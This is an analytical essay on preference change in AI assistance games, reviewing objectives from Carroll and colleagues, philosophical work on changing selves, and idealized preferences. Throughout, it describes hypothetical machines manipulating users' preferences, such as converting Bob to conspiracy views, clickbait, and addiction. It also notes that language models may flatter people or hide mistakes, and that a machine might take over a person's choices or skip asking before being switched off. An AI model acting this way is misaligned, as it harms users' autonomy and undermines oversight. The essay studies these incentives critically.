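Shorter plans may help, since Bob is safe from a machine that plans only two steps ahead. The paper's first theorem partly supports this. It covers finite, deterministic cases with two values of θ, where the machine can change the first into the second but not back. If the long-run average of the momentary ratings is higher after the change than under any policy that avoids it, then every optimal policy makes the change once the plan is long enough. This is because the change loses a fixed number of points, while the gain keeps growing. For example, a change that loses 1,000 points and then gains a tenth of a point per step makes up the loss after 10,000 steps. Bob falls just outside the theorem, because inaction changes him back, but the same arithmetic applies to him.

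Short planning horizons create other incentives. Clickbait gets a click now but makes readers distrust later recommendations. A system that plans only one step ahead will choose it, whereas one that plans further ahead will account for the lost trust. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon could also let a system learn how to make people addicted, which a system with a short horizon would never learn.

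It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. By 2016, YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. Although the system chose one video at a time, its prediction depended on everything the user and the system would do afterwards. Carroll and colleagues argue that repeatedly retraining such a system on its own results amounts to reinforcement learning. With accurate enough predictions, the system would reach the same policy as one that plans for the whole session.

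### Serving the preferences a person starts with

A designer might instead tell the machine to serve the θ that the person has at the beginning. If later preferences don't count, the machine seems to gain nothing by changing them. This works for Bob if he starts with his original outlook. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the machine learns his preferences, it will show him conspiracy content forever. If he somehow returned to his old outlook and asked it to stop, it would ignore him and convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences every few months might not help, because if the machine has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will give the same answers.

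This matters for assistance games because their fixed θ is also the initial one. Carroll and colleagues note that inverse reinforcement learning comes close to serving a person's initial preferences if giving demonstrations doesn't change her. If her preferences change while the machine is learning, it will fit a single θ to behaviour that came from several different sets of preferences. That θ may be a mixture that matches none of them, and optimizing it can still give the machine an incentive to change her.

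The paper also uses a version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which players cook together. The human comes to enjoy whichever job she has been doing. Her θ is 0 if she cares only about delivering plates and 1 if she cares only about delivering onions. Each onion she delivers moves θ halfway to 1, and each plate moves it halfway to 0. A soup needs three onions and one plate, so someone who prefers delivering onions can earn up to 2 points more per soup than someone who prefers delivering plates.

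A robot that adds up momentary ratings would therefore block the plates until she took up onions. A robot that served her initial preference for plates would stop her from picking up a single onion, even when that would help the team, because one onion moves θ from 0 to 0.5. Both robots would get in her way to control what she will like, though these are descriptions of optimal behavior, not experimental results.

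Lock-in can also be gradual. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. V stands for a user's values, M for the assistant's model of them, and E for the values that best suit current social conditions. At each step, M moves a fraction λ of the way towards V, while V moves a fraction α towards M and a fraction w towards E. Other people and random exploration also affect V. Leaving those out, if E drifts at a steady speed v, the update rules imply that the user eventually trails behind it by

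E − V = (v / w) · (1 + α / λ).

Without the assistant's influence, the gap is v/w. An assistant with α = 0.5 and λ = 0.1 makes it six times as large, because it keeps pulling the user back towards an outdated picture of herself. She may not notice, since in this model she trusts the assistant as long as its picture of her is close to her own values, whether or not those values still suit her circumstances. But the gap counts as a loss only because the model defines E as the best values to have, and in Bob's case the difficulty is deciding which values are better.

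Serving a person's initial preferences can also have the opposite effect and change them into someone who regrets the change. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his assistant could motivate him to pursue it. By his present ratings, motivating him is the best thing the assistant can do, so it does. Once he is a poet, he hates the life and rates it at −10 per step for as long as the assistant keeps encouraging him.

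The assistant set out to make Derek a poet, and living as one changed his preferences as a side effect. Its objective counts only his original ratings, so it would continue with the same plan even if he rated his new life at −10,000 per step.

### Eight objectives

Seven of the eight objectives add up ratings of the form R(s, a; θ). They differ in which θ they use for the ratings, or in which steps and policies they consider. The eighth, ParetoUD, looks for a policy that is acceptable under every θ. In the table, H is the end of the interaction.

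| Objective | Whose rating of step t counts | Motive | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | θₜ, the person at that moment | She is the one living through it | Rewards turning her into someone who gives higher ratings |
| Final reward | θ_H, the person at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Ignores all earlier objections, so winning over the last self is enough |
| Initial reward | θ₀, the person at the start | The machine should gain nothing by changing her | Locks her in, or makes her unhappy in pursuit of an old goal |
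| Natural shifts reward | The θ she would have had by then without the machine, averaged over the possibilities | Allows for her own development | Cannot value improvements beyond that development, and may still change her for the worse |
| Constrained real-time reward | θₜ, but θ must develop exactly as it would without the machine | Rules out influence altogether | Rules out good influence too, and often everything except inaction |
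| Myopic reward | θₜ, ignoring all later steps | A machine that ignores the future cannot plan to exploit a changed person | Still allows clickbait, and makes the machine less capable |
| Privileged reward | One chosen θ*, for example that of an idealized self | Uses the right preferences, if someone can identify them | Someone has to choose θ*, and serving it may still move her away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every θ, each comparing the policy with inaction | No self should be worse off than without the machine | Often permits only inaction |

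The next table shows the best policy under each objective in three of the examples. Bob starts with his original outlook, and the machine plans at least three steps ahead. The clickbait example covers plans of one or two steps.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Converts him | Leaves him alone | News, then clickbait on the last step |
| Final reward | Converts him | Makes him a poet until the last step | News |
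| Initial reward | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts reward | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |
| Myopic reward | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait while the reader still trusts the site |
| Privileged reward | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
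| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |

Under final reward, the assistant encourages Derek until the last step and then stops. This is presumably because Derek will then have his old ambition back when he judges his years as a poet, and will be pleased with them even though he hated them at the time.

Standard training of language models may resemble final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it. A model can then earn more reward by flattering them or hiding its mistakes. Carroll and colleagues say that such comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions. For example, if a step is a whole reply instead of a single word fragment, the same training looks more like myopic reward.

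Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid harm in these three examples only because they recommend doing nothing or, in the clickbait example, the option that counts as doing nothing.

Each example proves that an objective can recommend a certain policy. Calling that policy a failure is a moral judgment, and Carroll and colleagues say readers may reject theirs. They chose the ratings themselves and tested no real people, so the examples do not show how often such conflicts arise or how strong they are.

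The paper also does not prove that every possible objective is unacceptable. It examines eight, all built from the same kind of ratings, and concludes that there may be no straightforward solution. The comparison of Bob and Diana comes closest to a general impossibility result, but it depends on the judgment that the two deserve different treatment, so it reveals no contradiction for someone who would leave them both alone.

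### Changes that every self accepts

ParetoUD is the authors' own proposal. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if every θ the person could reach rates it at least as highly as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total rating of all steps by that one θ. Among these policies, ParetoUD picks one that cannot be improved for any self without making it worse for another. It never needs to compare the ratings of two selves, so it avoids the trouble that Bob's bidding war caused for real-time reward.

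The objective can also allow an assistant to change someone. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Whichever career Taylor chooses, the future Taylor will be glad of the choice and will agree with the present Taylor that staying undecided is the worst outcome. The assistant may therefore encourage either career, and the objective doesn't determine which.

Cases like Taylor's are rare among the paper's examples, because a single dissenting self is enough to forbid a policy. This stops the assistant from showing Bob conspiracy content, but it also stops it from nudging Diana. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A man who firmly believed in a conspiracy might rate being talked out of it as worse than having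 no conversation. Unambiguous desirability would then forbid the conversation, even if he would be grateful for it afterwards.

Unanimity also becomes harder to reach as machines become more persuasive, because the condition covers every θ that some policy could produce, including policies the machine will never use. For example, if an assistant could persuade a woman to hate exercise, it could suggest a walk only if the version of her who hates exercise would also approve.

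The condition can also be too permissive. In another example, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. If an assistant frightens him about dehydration until he aims for three, he drinks two. His momentary rating falls from −1 to −5, because he is now anxious and still misses his target. ParetoUD nevertheless recommends this. Each θ includes a fixed level of anxiety that counts equally in its ratings of both policies, so the anxiety cancels out and only the extra water affects the comparison. The test compares how each self rates two courses of events, so it leaves out the harm of making Charlie a more anxious person. Carroll and colleagues mark this case as hard to assess.

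Both the condition and the paper's definition of influence also need a baseline. The machine influences a person if θ develops differently than it would have if the machine had done nothing. A therapy chatbot can do nothing by staying silent, but a news feed has to show something. The clickbait example counts ordinary news as inaction, which the paper acknowledges is somewhat arbitrary.

The choice of baseline can change what ParetoUD recommends. The trusting reader rates clickbait above news, and the disillusioned reader rates news above clickbait. If news is the baseline, the disillusioned reader vetoes any clickbait, so ParetoUD recommends news. But if the site already shows only clickbait and its owner counts that as doing nothing, clickbait becomes the baseline. The trusting reader then vetoes any switch to news, and ParetoUD recommends clickbait. Both readers have the same preferences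 in each case, so ParetoUD's protection depends on someone choosing a good baseline.

### Parfit, Paul and Pettigrew

Philosophers have studied the same problem as it arises for a person making decisions about her own life. Carroll and colleagues adapted Derek's story from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). According to Luper's *Past Desires and the Dead*, Parfit holds that people have no reason to fulfil desires they no longer care about, a claim Luper doubts.

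If Parfit is right, a Derek who has stopped wanting to be a poet has no reason to pursue his old ambition, and his assistant has no reason to serve it. That counts against using initial reward. But by the same principle, Bob's objection to conspiracy content would stop counting as soon as the content had changed his preferences. Parfit's claim concerns what someone has reason to do after his desires have changed, so it doesn't settle whether a machine may change them in the first place.

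Whether Bob's desires are conditional doesn't settle which of them the assistant should serve. The University of Oxford's *Past Desires and Well-being*, an abstract for a philosophy talk, calls a desire conditional if the person wants it satisfied only if she still has it. Someone who wants a swim this afternoon, for example, usually wants it only if she still feels like it by then. Bob's desire to avoid conspiracy content is unconditional, because he wants none even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. But if he does become one, his new desire for the content is also unconditional, because he wants it even if he later stops being one. The distinction could still help someone whose old desire was conditional.

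L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience challenges the idea that a person could settle such conflicts in advance. Some experiences are epistemically transformative, meaning that a person can't know what they are like before having them. Tasting durian is a minor example. Experiences can also be personally transformative, meaning that they change what someone values. Having a child may be both. Carroll and colleagues summarize Paul as arguing that there is no rational basis for making decisions that change the self.

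This undermines the DR-MDP's assumption that the machine can know all the ratings. A woman without children cannot report how she would rate her life as a mother, and data from thousands of mothers would show only how people like her tend to rate theirs. Even a perfect prediction would not resolve the original conflict, because she would still have to decide how much weight to give values that are foreign to her now just because they will later be hers.

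Tomašev and colleagues take Paul's work as a reason not to freeze preferences, because anchoring someone to her current values may prevent the experiences that change values. This counts against the initial reward objective, but it doesn't favour any of the other seven.

Paul and Sunstein also worry that if the test of a nudge is whether people judge themselves better off, a nudge can pass simply by changing their values. Pettigrew looked for a better test in a paper on nudging. Carroll and colleagues report that his test requires the person to judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it, and they describe unambiguous desirability as an extension of this test to whole policies.

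Pettigrew's theory of how people should choose for themselves is more permissive. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, considers and rejects several ways of avoiding the conflict. One of them treats a person's utilities as never really changing, much like the proposal to put θ in the state. Another assumes that she has one true utility function, as privileged reward does. His own solution treats her as a group of past, present and future selves. She should use her present beliefs about what will happen, Pettigrew argues, and a weighted average of what her selves want:

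value(a) = Σₓ P(x | a) · Σᵢ wᵢ · uᵢ(x),

where x is an outcome, uᵢ is the utility that self i assigns to it, and wᵢ is that self's weight.

A machine could maximize this formula, so it might serve as a ninth objective. Nobody has applied it to Bob in this form, but his ratings make the calculation easy. Suppose his present self gets weight w and a single future self gets weight 1 − w. If the assistant shows him ten steps of conspiracy content, his present self values that at −1,000 and the convert he becomes values it at 1,000, for a weighted average of 1,000(1 − 2w). If it does nothing, both selves have his original outlook and the average is 100. The machine should therefore convert him if w is below 0.45 and leave him alone if it is above.

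Giving past, present and future selves equal weight leads to lock-in, just as initial reward does, because it keeps Bob in whichever state he is in. If he has never been a conspiracy theorist, converting him scores −333 and leaving him alone scores 100. If he has recently become one, continuing scores 333 and stopping scores −267, even though his past self still objects.

Carroll and colleagues think Pettigrew has made significant progress, but they doubt his weights can guide a machine through a long series of decisions. A machine that sets new weights at every step may start plans that it later abandons. The weights may also count some things twice, since Bob's low rating of conspiracy content may already reflect how little he cares about the happiness of the conspiracy theorist he would become.

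A person who chooses for herself can set her own weights, and if she gives her future self too much weight, the mistake is hers. A machine would have to take the weights from its designer or infer them from her behaviour, which the machine can change. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) says that philosophers have discussed preference change at length as a problem for rational choice but have hardly considered what it means for autonomy.

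None of the three philosophers selects one of the eight objectives, but a designer could restrict how the machine may change people without first deciding whose ratings count. *Constructive Alignment* uses people's meta-preferences to set such restrictions. The machine pursues its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only through policies that respect limits on how far it may shift her beliefs and preferences. Bob could rule out conversion in advance and Diana could agree to a nudge, so the machine could distinguish two cases that it cannot tell apart from the ratings. But meta-preferences can change too. After his conversion, Bob might lift his own restriction, and the machine would have to decide whether the new Bob had the authority to do so.

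## Can the reward parameter stand for what a person would want on reflection?

Perhaps neither version of Bob has the authority to decide what his assistant should show him, but a better-informed Bob might. If he checked the conspiracy theories against the evidence and thought for as long as he liked, he might reach a settled view of what he wanted to watch. Designers could let θ stand for this idealized preference, meaning what a person would want under improved conditions such as full information and careful reflection.

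On this reading, θ stays fixed while people change their minds. Someone who has never tasted durian doesn't yet know her θ, the hungry shopper is wrong about his, and a person who revises her opinions after thinking them over may be getting closer to hers.

### Where the idea comes from

Philosophers turned to idealized preferences because people often want things out of ignorance. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a man who wants to drink a glass of bleach because he thinks it is water. In 1874 Henry Sidgwick considered defining a man's future good as what he would now desire if he foresaw all the consequences of his options. The economist John Harsanyi later distinguished the preferences people show from their "true" ones, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a suitable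 state of mind. Similarly, the philosopher Richard Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts.

A person can have good reason to want something that she would not want if she were fully informed. A woman who wants to see a film has good reason to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her already knows and doesn't want to look it up. A machine that adopted the informed woman's desires would therefore not look up the time for her. Peter Railton avoided this problem by asking what the informed person would want her actual, uninformed self to want. The informed self then acts as an adviser, and θ has to rate events in the life of the person being advised.

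Eliezer Yudkowsky adapted the idea in 2004 as a goal for a superintelligent machine and called it coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the machine would do what people would want if they knew everything it knew, thought as fast as it did, understood themselves perfectly and had more self-control. It would act only to the extent that most people would then want the same thing. For example, nearly everyone might object to being turned into paperclips but still disagree about pizza toppings. CEV covers all of humanity, whereas an assistance game with one human needs only that person's reflective preferences.

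### What happens to the game

Let θ* be what the human would want on reflection. The shared reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴹ; θ*), is still well defined as long as θ* exists, but she no longer observes θ*. She has only her present view of what she wants, ω, which replaces θ in the noisily rational formula.

To learn about θ* from her actions, the machine has to average over all the views she might hold:

P(a | s, θ*) = Σ_ω P(a | s, ω) · P(ω | θ*).

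The last factor, which is new, is the probability that someone whose reflective preferences are θ* currently holds the view ω. In the original game, ω always equals θ*.

Suppose her view stays the same while the machine watches her take n actions. Their joint probability is

P(a₁, …, aₙ | θ*) = Σ_ω P(ω | θ*) · Πₜ P(aₜ | sₜ, ω).

With enough varied evidence, the machine becomes sure of ω. Its belief about θ*, what she would want on reflection, is then proportional to P(ω | θ*) · P(θ*), and watching her further does not change it.

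The stationery example shows how much depends on the new factor. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a paperclip's value on reflection is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The human's present view is right with probability r, and otherwise she believes the opposite. She makes two staples, so the machine knows that she currently puts the value at 0.1. Its estimate of the value on reflection is

0.1r + 0.9(1 − r) = 0.9 − 0.8r.

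As before, the machine makes ninety staples if its estimate is below 4/9, ninety paperclips if it is above 5/9, and otherwise fifty of each.

| Chance that her present view is right (r) | Machine's estimate of θ* | Machine's reply to two staples |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.18 | Ninety staples |
| 50% | 0.50 | Fifty of each |
| 20% | 0.74 | Ninety paperclips |

Her behaviour can't reveal r, because half of all such people will make two staples and half two paperclips, whatever r is. The designer's choice of r alone determines whether the machine follows her, hedges or does the opposite of what she shows it.

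Several results about assistance games then rest on assumptions that no longer hold. The reduction to a one-player problem relied on a lookup table from θ to actions, but the person can't use a table for θ* because she doesn't know θ*. She could use a table for ω, but the hidden state would then have to include both parameters, so the number of states would grow from |S| · |Θ| to |S| · |Θ| · |Ω|, where Ω is the set of views she might hold. The two players also no longer try to maximize the same reward. Both still receive the reward for θ*, but she tries to maximize the reward for ω, so even her most careful teaching may clearly convey the wrong goal.

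The off-switch theorem assumed that she knows an action's value. Let U* be its value on reflection and Û her present estimate. If she approves whenever Û is at least 0, waiting yields

E[U* · 1(Û ≥ 0)],

where the second factor is 1 when she approves and 0 when she refuses. This can be worse than acting at once. The theorem does survive under a weaker assumption, in which Û is the correct average of U* given everything she knows, and she knows everything the machine knows. Waiting then yields E[max(Û, 0)], which is at least max(E[U*], 0) by the original argument. The Amsterdam office workers would fail the first condition, since their predictions leaned towards their present appetite. A machine that knows more than its user would violate the second.

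### Five explanations of a snack

A designer who doesn't want to supply P(ω | θ*) by hand might try to have the machine learn it from behaviour along with θ*. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined this approach under the generous assumption that the machine already knows what a person would do in every situation. In their terms, a planner is whatever turns her reward function into behaviour, including all her biases. A planner p and a reward function R explain her behaviour π if p(R) = π.

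Every reward function can explain every behaviour, because for any behaviour, one possible planner produces it whatever the reward is. This could lead to large losses. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem showing that, whatever the machine does, some reward function makes its loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

Preferring simpler explanations, as scientists normally do when one looks contrived, doesn't let us rule out a planner that ignores the reward. For example, five explanations fit both choices of an office worker who orders fruit a week ahead but takes chocolate when the snacks arrive.

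| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses | What a helper should bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak will | Fruit | Correctly when planning, wrongly on the day | Fruit |
| Poor planning | Chocolate | Wrongly when planning, correctly on the day | Chocolate |
| Perfect rationality | Whatever she picks each time | Always correctly | Whatever she picks |
| Pure habit | Nothing in particular | By a fixed routine | Anything |
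| Perversity | Whatever she turns down | Always wrongly | Whatever she turns down |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function produces the person's behaviour, so the program can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Explanations that treat the person as perfectly rational, purely habitual or perverse come close to this minimum, because each needs only a description of what she does and a few extra lines, such as "reward her for doing that".

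We can turn the weak-will explanation into the poor-planning one, or vice versa, by reversing both what she wants and how she chooses. This takes two minus signs in a program, so the explanations are about equally simple. The machine therefore can't decide whether to bring fruit or chocolate by choosing the simpler explanation, and it can't reject either one here as absurd.

The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true explanation has a one-letter name. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that any sensible account of a person is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it must specify how strong each bias is. For instance, it would have to explain why arbitrary numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even if the accounts were equally complex, simplicity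 could not be used to identify the sensible one.

Asking her what she wants doesn't solve the problem, because her answers are behaviour too. If she says she wants fruit, she is right under the weak-will explanation, but under the poor-planning explanation she is making the same mistake as when she orders.

Observing how a person reasons, as well as how she acts, might help show what she wants. In a poker example from an appendix, Alice holds a strong hand and stays in against Bob, who is betting with great confidence. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will win. Or she may be in love with him, want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that she will lose. Her action is the same under these opposite goals. An observer could tell which goal she had if he could see whether her reasoning relied on the odds or on Bob's manner, but he would first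 have to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls a similar task the easy goal inference problem. The machine has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it only has to find some reasonable approximation to what she wants. He considers even this problem wide open. Better prediction doesn't help, because a perfect model of a person would only let the machine imitate her. To do better than she does, it needs a model of her mistakes that separates what it should copy from what it should correct. The factor P(ω | θ*) is a model of this kind. Christiano expects such a model to be about as hard to write as a complete model of human behaviour, and engineers can't train it in the usual way, because predictive accuracy doesn't measure whether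 it identifies a person's mistakes correctly.

He thinks the problem is manageable in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally and simple error models are good enough, but less so in designing a city. Progress in cognitive science might help, but he thinks it is more likely to show that the question was badly defined.

People nevertheless often agree about one another's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions, which they call normative assumptions, about what others want and how they go wrong. Designers can build such assumptions into a machine. For example, in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues infer people's goals even from failed plans by assuming that people plan a limited way ahead and replan as they go. The impossibility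 result therefore rules out a machine that learns everything from behaviour, but not one that starts with good assumptions. However, observing more behaviour will not expose a bad assumption if every explanation predicts the same behaviour.

A machine that did identify θ* correctly would have a reason to take over. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if a person isn't fully rational, a machine can score higher on her own reward function by replacing her way of choosing with a better one. Their formal model includes nothing that represents her mental integrity or her right to run her own life, so this replacement counts as help in the model.

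### Does reflection have a single result?

So far θ* has been hard to find, but it may also not exist. The LessWrong post describes four objections that the philosopher David Sobel raised in 1994. He noted that a person's outlook changes over time, so idealizing her at twenty and at forty may produce two advisers who disagree. Choosing one of them seems arbitrary, and combining them requires a rule for weighing their judgments against each other.

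Sobel also held that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can leave a person unable to experience another without prejudice. A fully informed adviser would therefore have to live each life in turn, forgetting the previous one every time, and recover all the memories at the end. But she may still misjudge a life she remembers, because remembering a quiet life in a convent after twenty years as a touring musician is very different from living it with no other life to compare it to. The procedure might also drive her insane. If it did not, she might be so used to her perfected state that she thought her ordinary self would be better off dead.

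Connie Rosati, who gave ideal adviser theories their name, doubts that anyone could be fully informed in the sense these theories require. What a life is like depends on the character of the person living it, so someone who experienced every possible life from the inside would need many characters. It is unclear why the result would be one person with one point of view.

A comment under the post, evidently by Yudkowsky, disputes that living a life always makes someone a better judge of it. He writes that if he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he doesn't want that to count as a reason to give him any. On this view, the adviser needs to know what each life would be like but should judge it by the values the person already has. This avoids the amnesia, but it makes θ* depend heavily on her present values, which reflection was supposed to improve.

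The result may also depend on the order in which a person considers things. Suppose a woman values a paperclip at 0.5 and hears one argument for paperclips and one for staples. The argument for paperclips moves that value halfway to 1, and the argument for staples moves it halfway to 0. If she hears the argument for paperclips last, the value goes from 0.5 to 0.25 and then to 0.625. If she hears the argument for staples last, it goes to 0.75 and then to 0.375. A machine would make ninety paperclips if it served the first result and ninety staples if it served the second.

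More reflection doesn't settle her view. If she alternates between the two arguments forever, her view ends up swinging between one third and two thirds. Designers could call her susceptibility to order a flaw and idealize it away, since order would make no difference to an ideal Bayesian. But they would then have to decide how much weight each argument deserves, and her own way of thinking doesn't determine that.

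These objections matter little in the case of the man with the bleach, since any adviser would tell him not to drink it. They matter most in choices between ways of life, and in close decisions where small differences in how advisers weigh the reasons change the answer.

### The rational agent inside

Economists who want to measure people's welfare face the same problem when choices are inconsistent. They often treat the inconsistencies as mistakes and reconstruct the preferences that the person would have acted on without those mistakes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this imagines a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its consistent preferences. Economists offer no account of the inner agent's own psychology.

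Their examples show why removing the shell may leave no definite preference. In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12 when asked to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Owning the mug is a poor reason to more than double its value, so at least one of the valuations is wrong, but the experiment doesn't show whether the owners valued the mug too highly or the other students valued it too little.

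Another example, known as the Allais paradox, concerns gambles. Many people prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble that gives $2,500,000 with probability 0.10, $500,000 with probability 0.89 and otherwise nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000 to an 11 percent chance of $500,000. If u is the utility of money and getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference implies that

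0.11 · u($500,000) > 0.10 · u($2,500,000),

and the second implies the reverse. Expected utility theory requires people to change one of these preferences but permits either change. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. What such people would want on reflection may depend on which argument they hear.

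Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. If two companies sell identical electricity, we can safely assume that customers would rather pay less, even though many fail to pick the cheaper tariff. Prices rank the tariffs independently of anyone's psychology, but nothing similar ranks an apple against a chocolate bar.

Defenders of purified preferences do not have to assume an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* (Beck, 2023) bases these preferences on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on a reasoning process inside her. *The precision fallacy* (Thoma, 2026) likewise suggests thinking of them as the preferences a person ought to have, given everything she cares about. This description fits θ* well, because θ* was never supposed to be something already in her head.

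But Thoma argues that these preferences may still be indeterminate. In her example, someone compares three flats. Flat C is small, close to nature and a medium commute from work. Flat D is medium-sized and far from nature, with a short commute. Flat E is large, with a long commute, and a medium distance from nature. The person prefers D to C, E to D, and C to E. These preferences form a cycle, so at least one has to change, but it may be that neither the theory of rationality nor the person's desires determine which.

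| Preference that changes | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| C over E | E, D, C |
| E over D | D, C, E |
| D over C | C, E, D |

Each correction changes only one preference, and each puts a different flat first. Thoma calls it a fallacy to infer that because people ought to have precise preferences, there must already be precise preferences that are right for them. Until this person makes up her mind, no particular ranking measures her welfare, so an assistant that picks one is deciding for her rather than discovering which ranking is right for her.

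### Serving what every route supports

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* replies to Sobel that CEV only has to help a machine find out with reasonable accuracy what is good for someone, not define it, so an imperfect procedure may be good enough. Only part of this reply applies to assistance games, because there θ* defines the reward, and approximating θ* makes sense only if there is something to approximate.

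The post also proposes a parliament. A machine would simulate many versions of a person, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths, and let a selection of them vote and trade. No version has to live more than one life, so none needs amnesia. The post acknowledges that the outcome depends on which versions are selected, since a parliament drawn at random might consist mostly of versions whose lives had driven them mad. The machine might also have moral obligations to realistic simulations.

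Voting may also bring back the problem it was meant to solve. Suppose the three corrected rankings of the flats each get one seat. Two members prefer D to C, two prefer E to D, and two prefer C to E, so majority rule reproduces the circle. The members could escape it by bargaining over how much each flat matters to them, but someone would have to choose a common scale for comparing the strength of their preferences.

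A more cautious machine would act only where all the members agree. It would apply Carroll and colleagues' test of unambiguous desirability, but give a veto only to the selves a person could become through admissible reflection. If watching a feed of conspiracy content is not an admissible way to reflect, Bob's conspiracy-theorist self would have no veto.

In the stationery example, suppose making fifty of each counts as inaction. If reflection could end at either 0.375 or 0.625, ninety paperclips would be worth 33.75 in the first case and 56.25 in the second, so the machine makes fifty of each. If every way of reflecting led to a value between 0.6 and 0.8, ninety paperclips would be worth at least 54, and the machine could make them.

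In the example of the flats, the machine can't choose for the person, but it can still negotiate a lower rent on whichever flat she picks. Thoma notes that the economists Bernheim and Rangel have developed welfare rankings that allow such gaps, which avoids the fallacy she identifies. The person loses the machine's help in deciding hard cases, although if her preferences are indeterminate, the machine had no basis for deciding them.

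The remaining difficulty is deciding which routes are admissible. Hypnosis and sleep deprivation are easy to exclude, but a year in a monastery, a persuasive novel or a long conversation with the machine itself is harder to judge. If designers exclude too much, θ* reflects their own idea of good thinking. If they exclude too little, the routes agree on almost nothing and the machine can do very little. Carroll and colleagues class CEV as a form of privileged reward, so someone has to make this choice. Serving the chosen preferences could still backfire, as it did for Derek.

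Designers could let the person choose how to reflect, but her opinion about that may also change as she reflects. Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* raises both this circularity and the problem that reflection may have no single result. He concludes that people can correct mistakes about how to get what they already value, but that no imagined version of themselves has authority automatically. People can decide how much authority to give each version. At some point a person has to decide who to be instead of predicting who she would become.

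A machine could help her reflect by discussing her choices with her, but the discussion would then affect what she concludes. The woman choosing between paperclips and staples had an equally good argument for each, so she would end up wanting whichever one the machine mentioned last.

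## What have the proponents conceded, and what have they answered?

The people who developed assistance games have raised most of these difficulties themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who reject preferences as the target of alignment, acknowledge this, citing Russell. Proponents have answered some within the model and others by changing what θ stands for. They have left the rest open, and Russell has become less confident about some of them.

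On the 2017 slide where he put "knows" in quotation marks, Russell also wrote that the human usually acts according to her value function. On another slide he described people as irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed. He called the claim that a person is provably better off with the robot a "desired theorem" and planned to make the theory gradually more realistic.

### Not knowing and being wrong

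Russell (2019) discusses these problems in the chapter of *Human Compatible* called "Complications: Us". He gives the example that he had deliberately never tasted durian, so he did not know whether he would like it. He could find out by trying some or by comparing his DNA with that of people who love or hate it. He separates this kind of ignorance from uncertainty that comes from limited computing power. For example, someone looking at two positions in Go may be unable to say which she prefers, although she knows that she wants to win.

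A school leaver choosing between becoming a librarian and becoming a coal miner faces both kinds of uncertainty, and she also doesn't know whether the local mine will stay open. Russell concludes that a choice between such loosely described options is only indirect evidence of what she prefers. He defines preferences over complete future lives instead. He imagines her watching a condensed film of each possible life and then saying which she would rather have. He holds that she has an answer, though she may be unable to predict it, and that it depends on who she is now.

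This reply keeps θ but redefines it as what she would say after watching two films that nobody can make. That is an idealized preference, so it has the problems that Sobel and Rosati found. Watching forty years of life as a miner might change her, and her verdict would then not depend only on who she was beforehand.

Russell writes that uncertainty about one's own preferences "does not cause any particular problems" for his approach, because algorithms already exist in which the person and the robot learn together. His example in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* is the assistive bandit. He adds that Robbie, the robot, may know Harriet's preferences better than she does. If Robbie can tell from her genes that she will despise durian, it will be nearly certain of this while she still has no idea. Five years later, however, a paper that Russell co-wrote showed that in the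 off-switch game, a machine that knows everything relevant that Harriet knows may have no reason to ask her.

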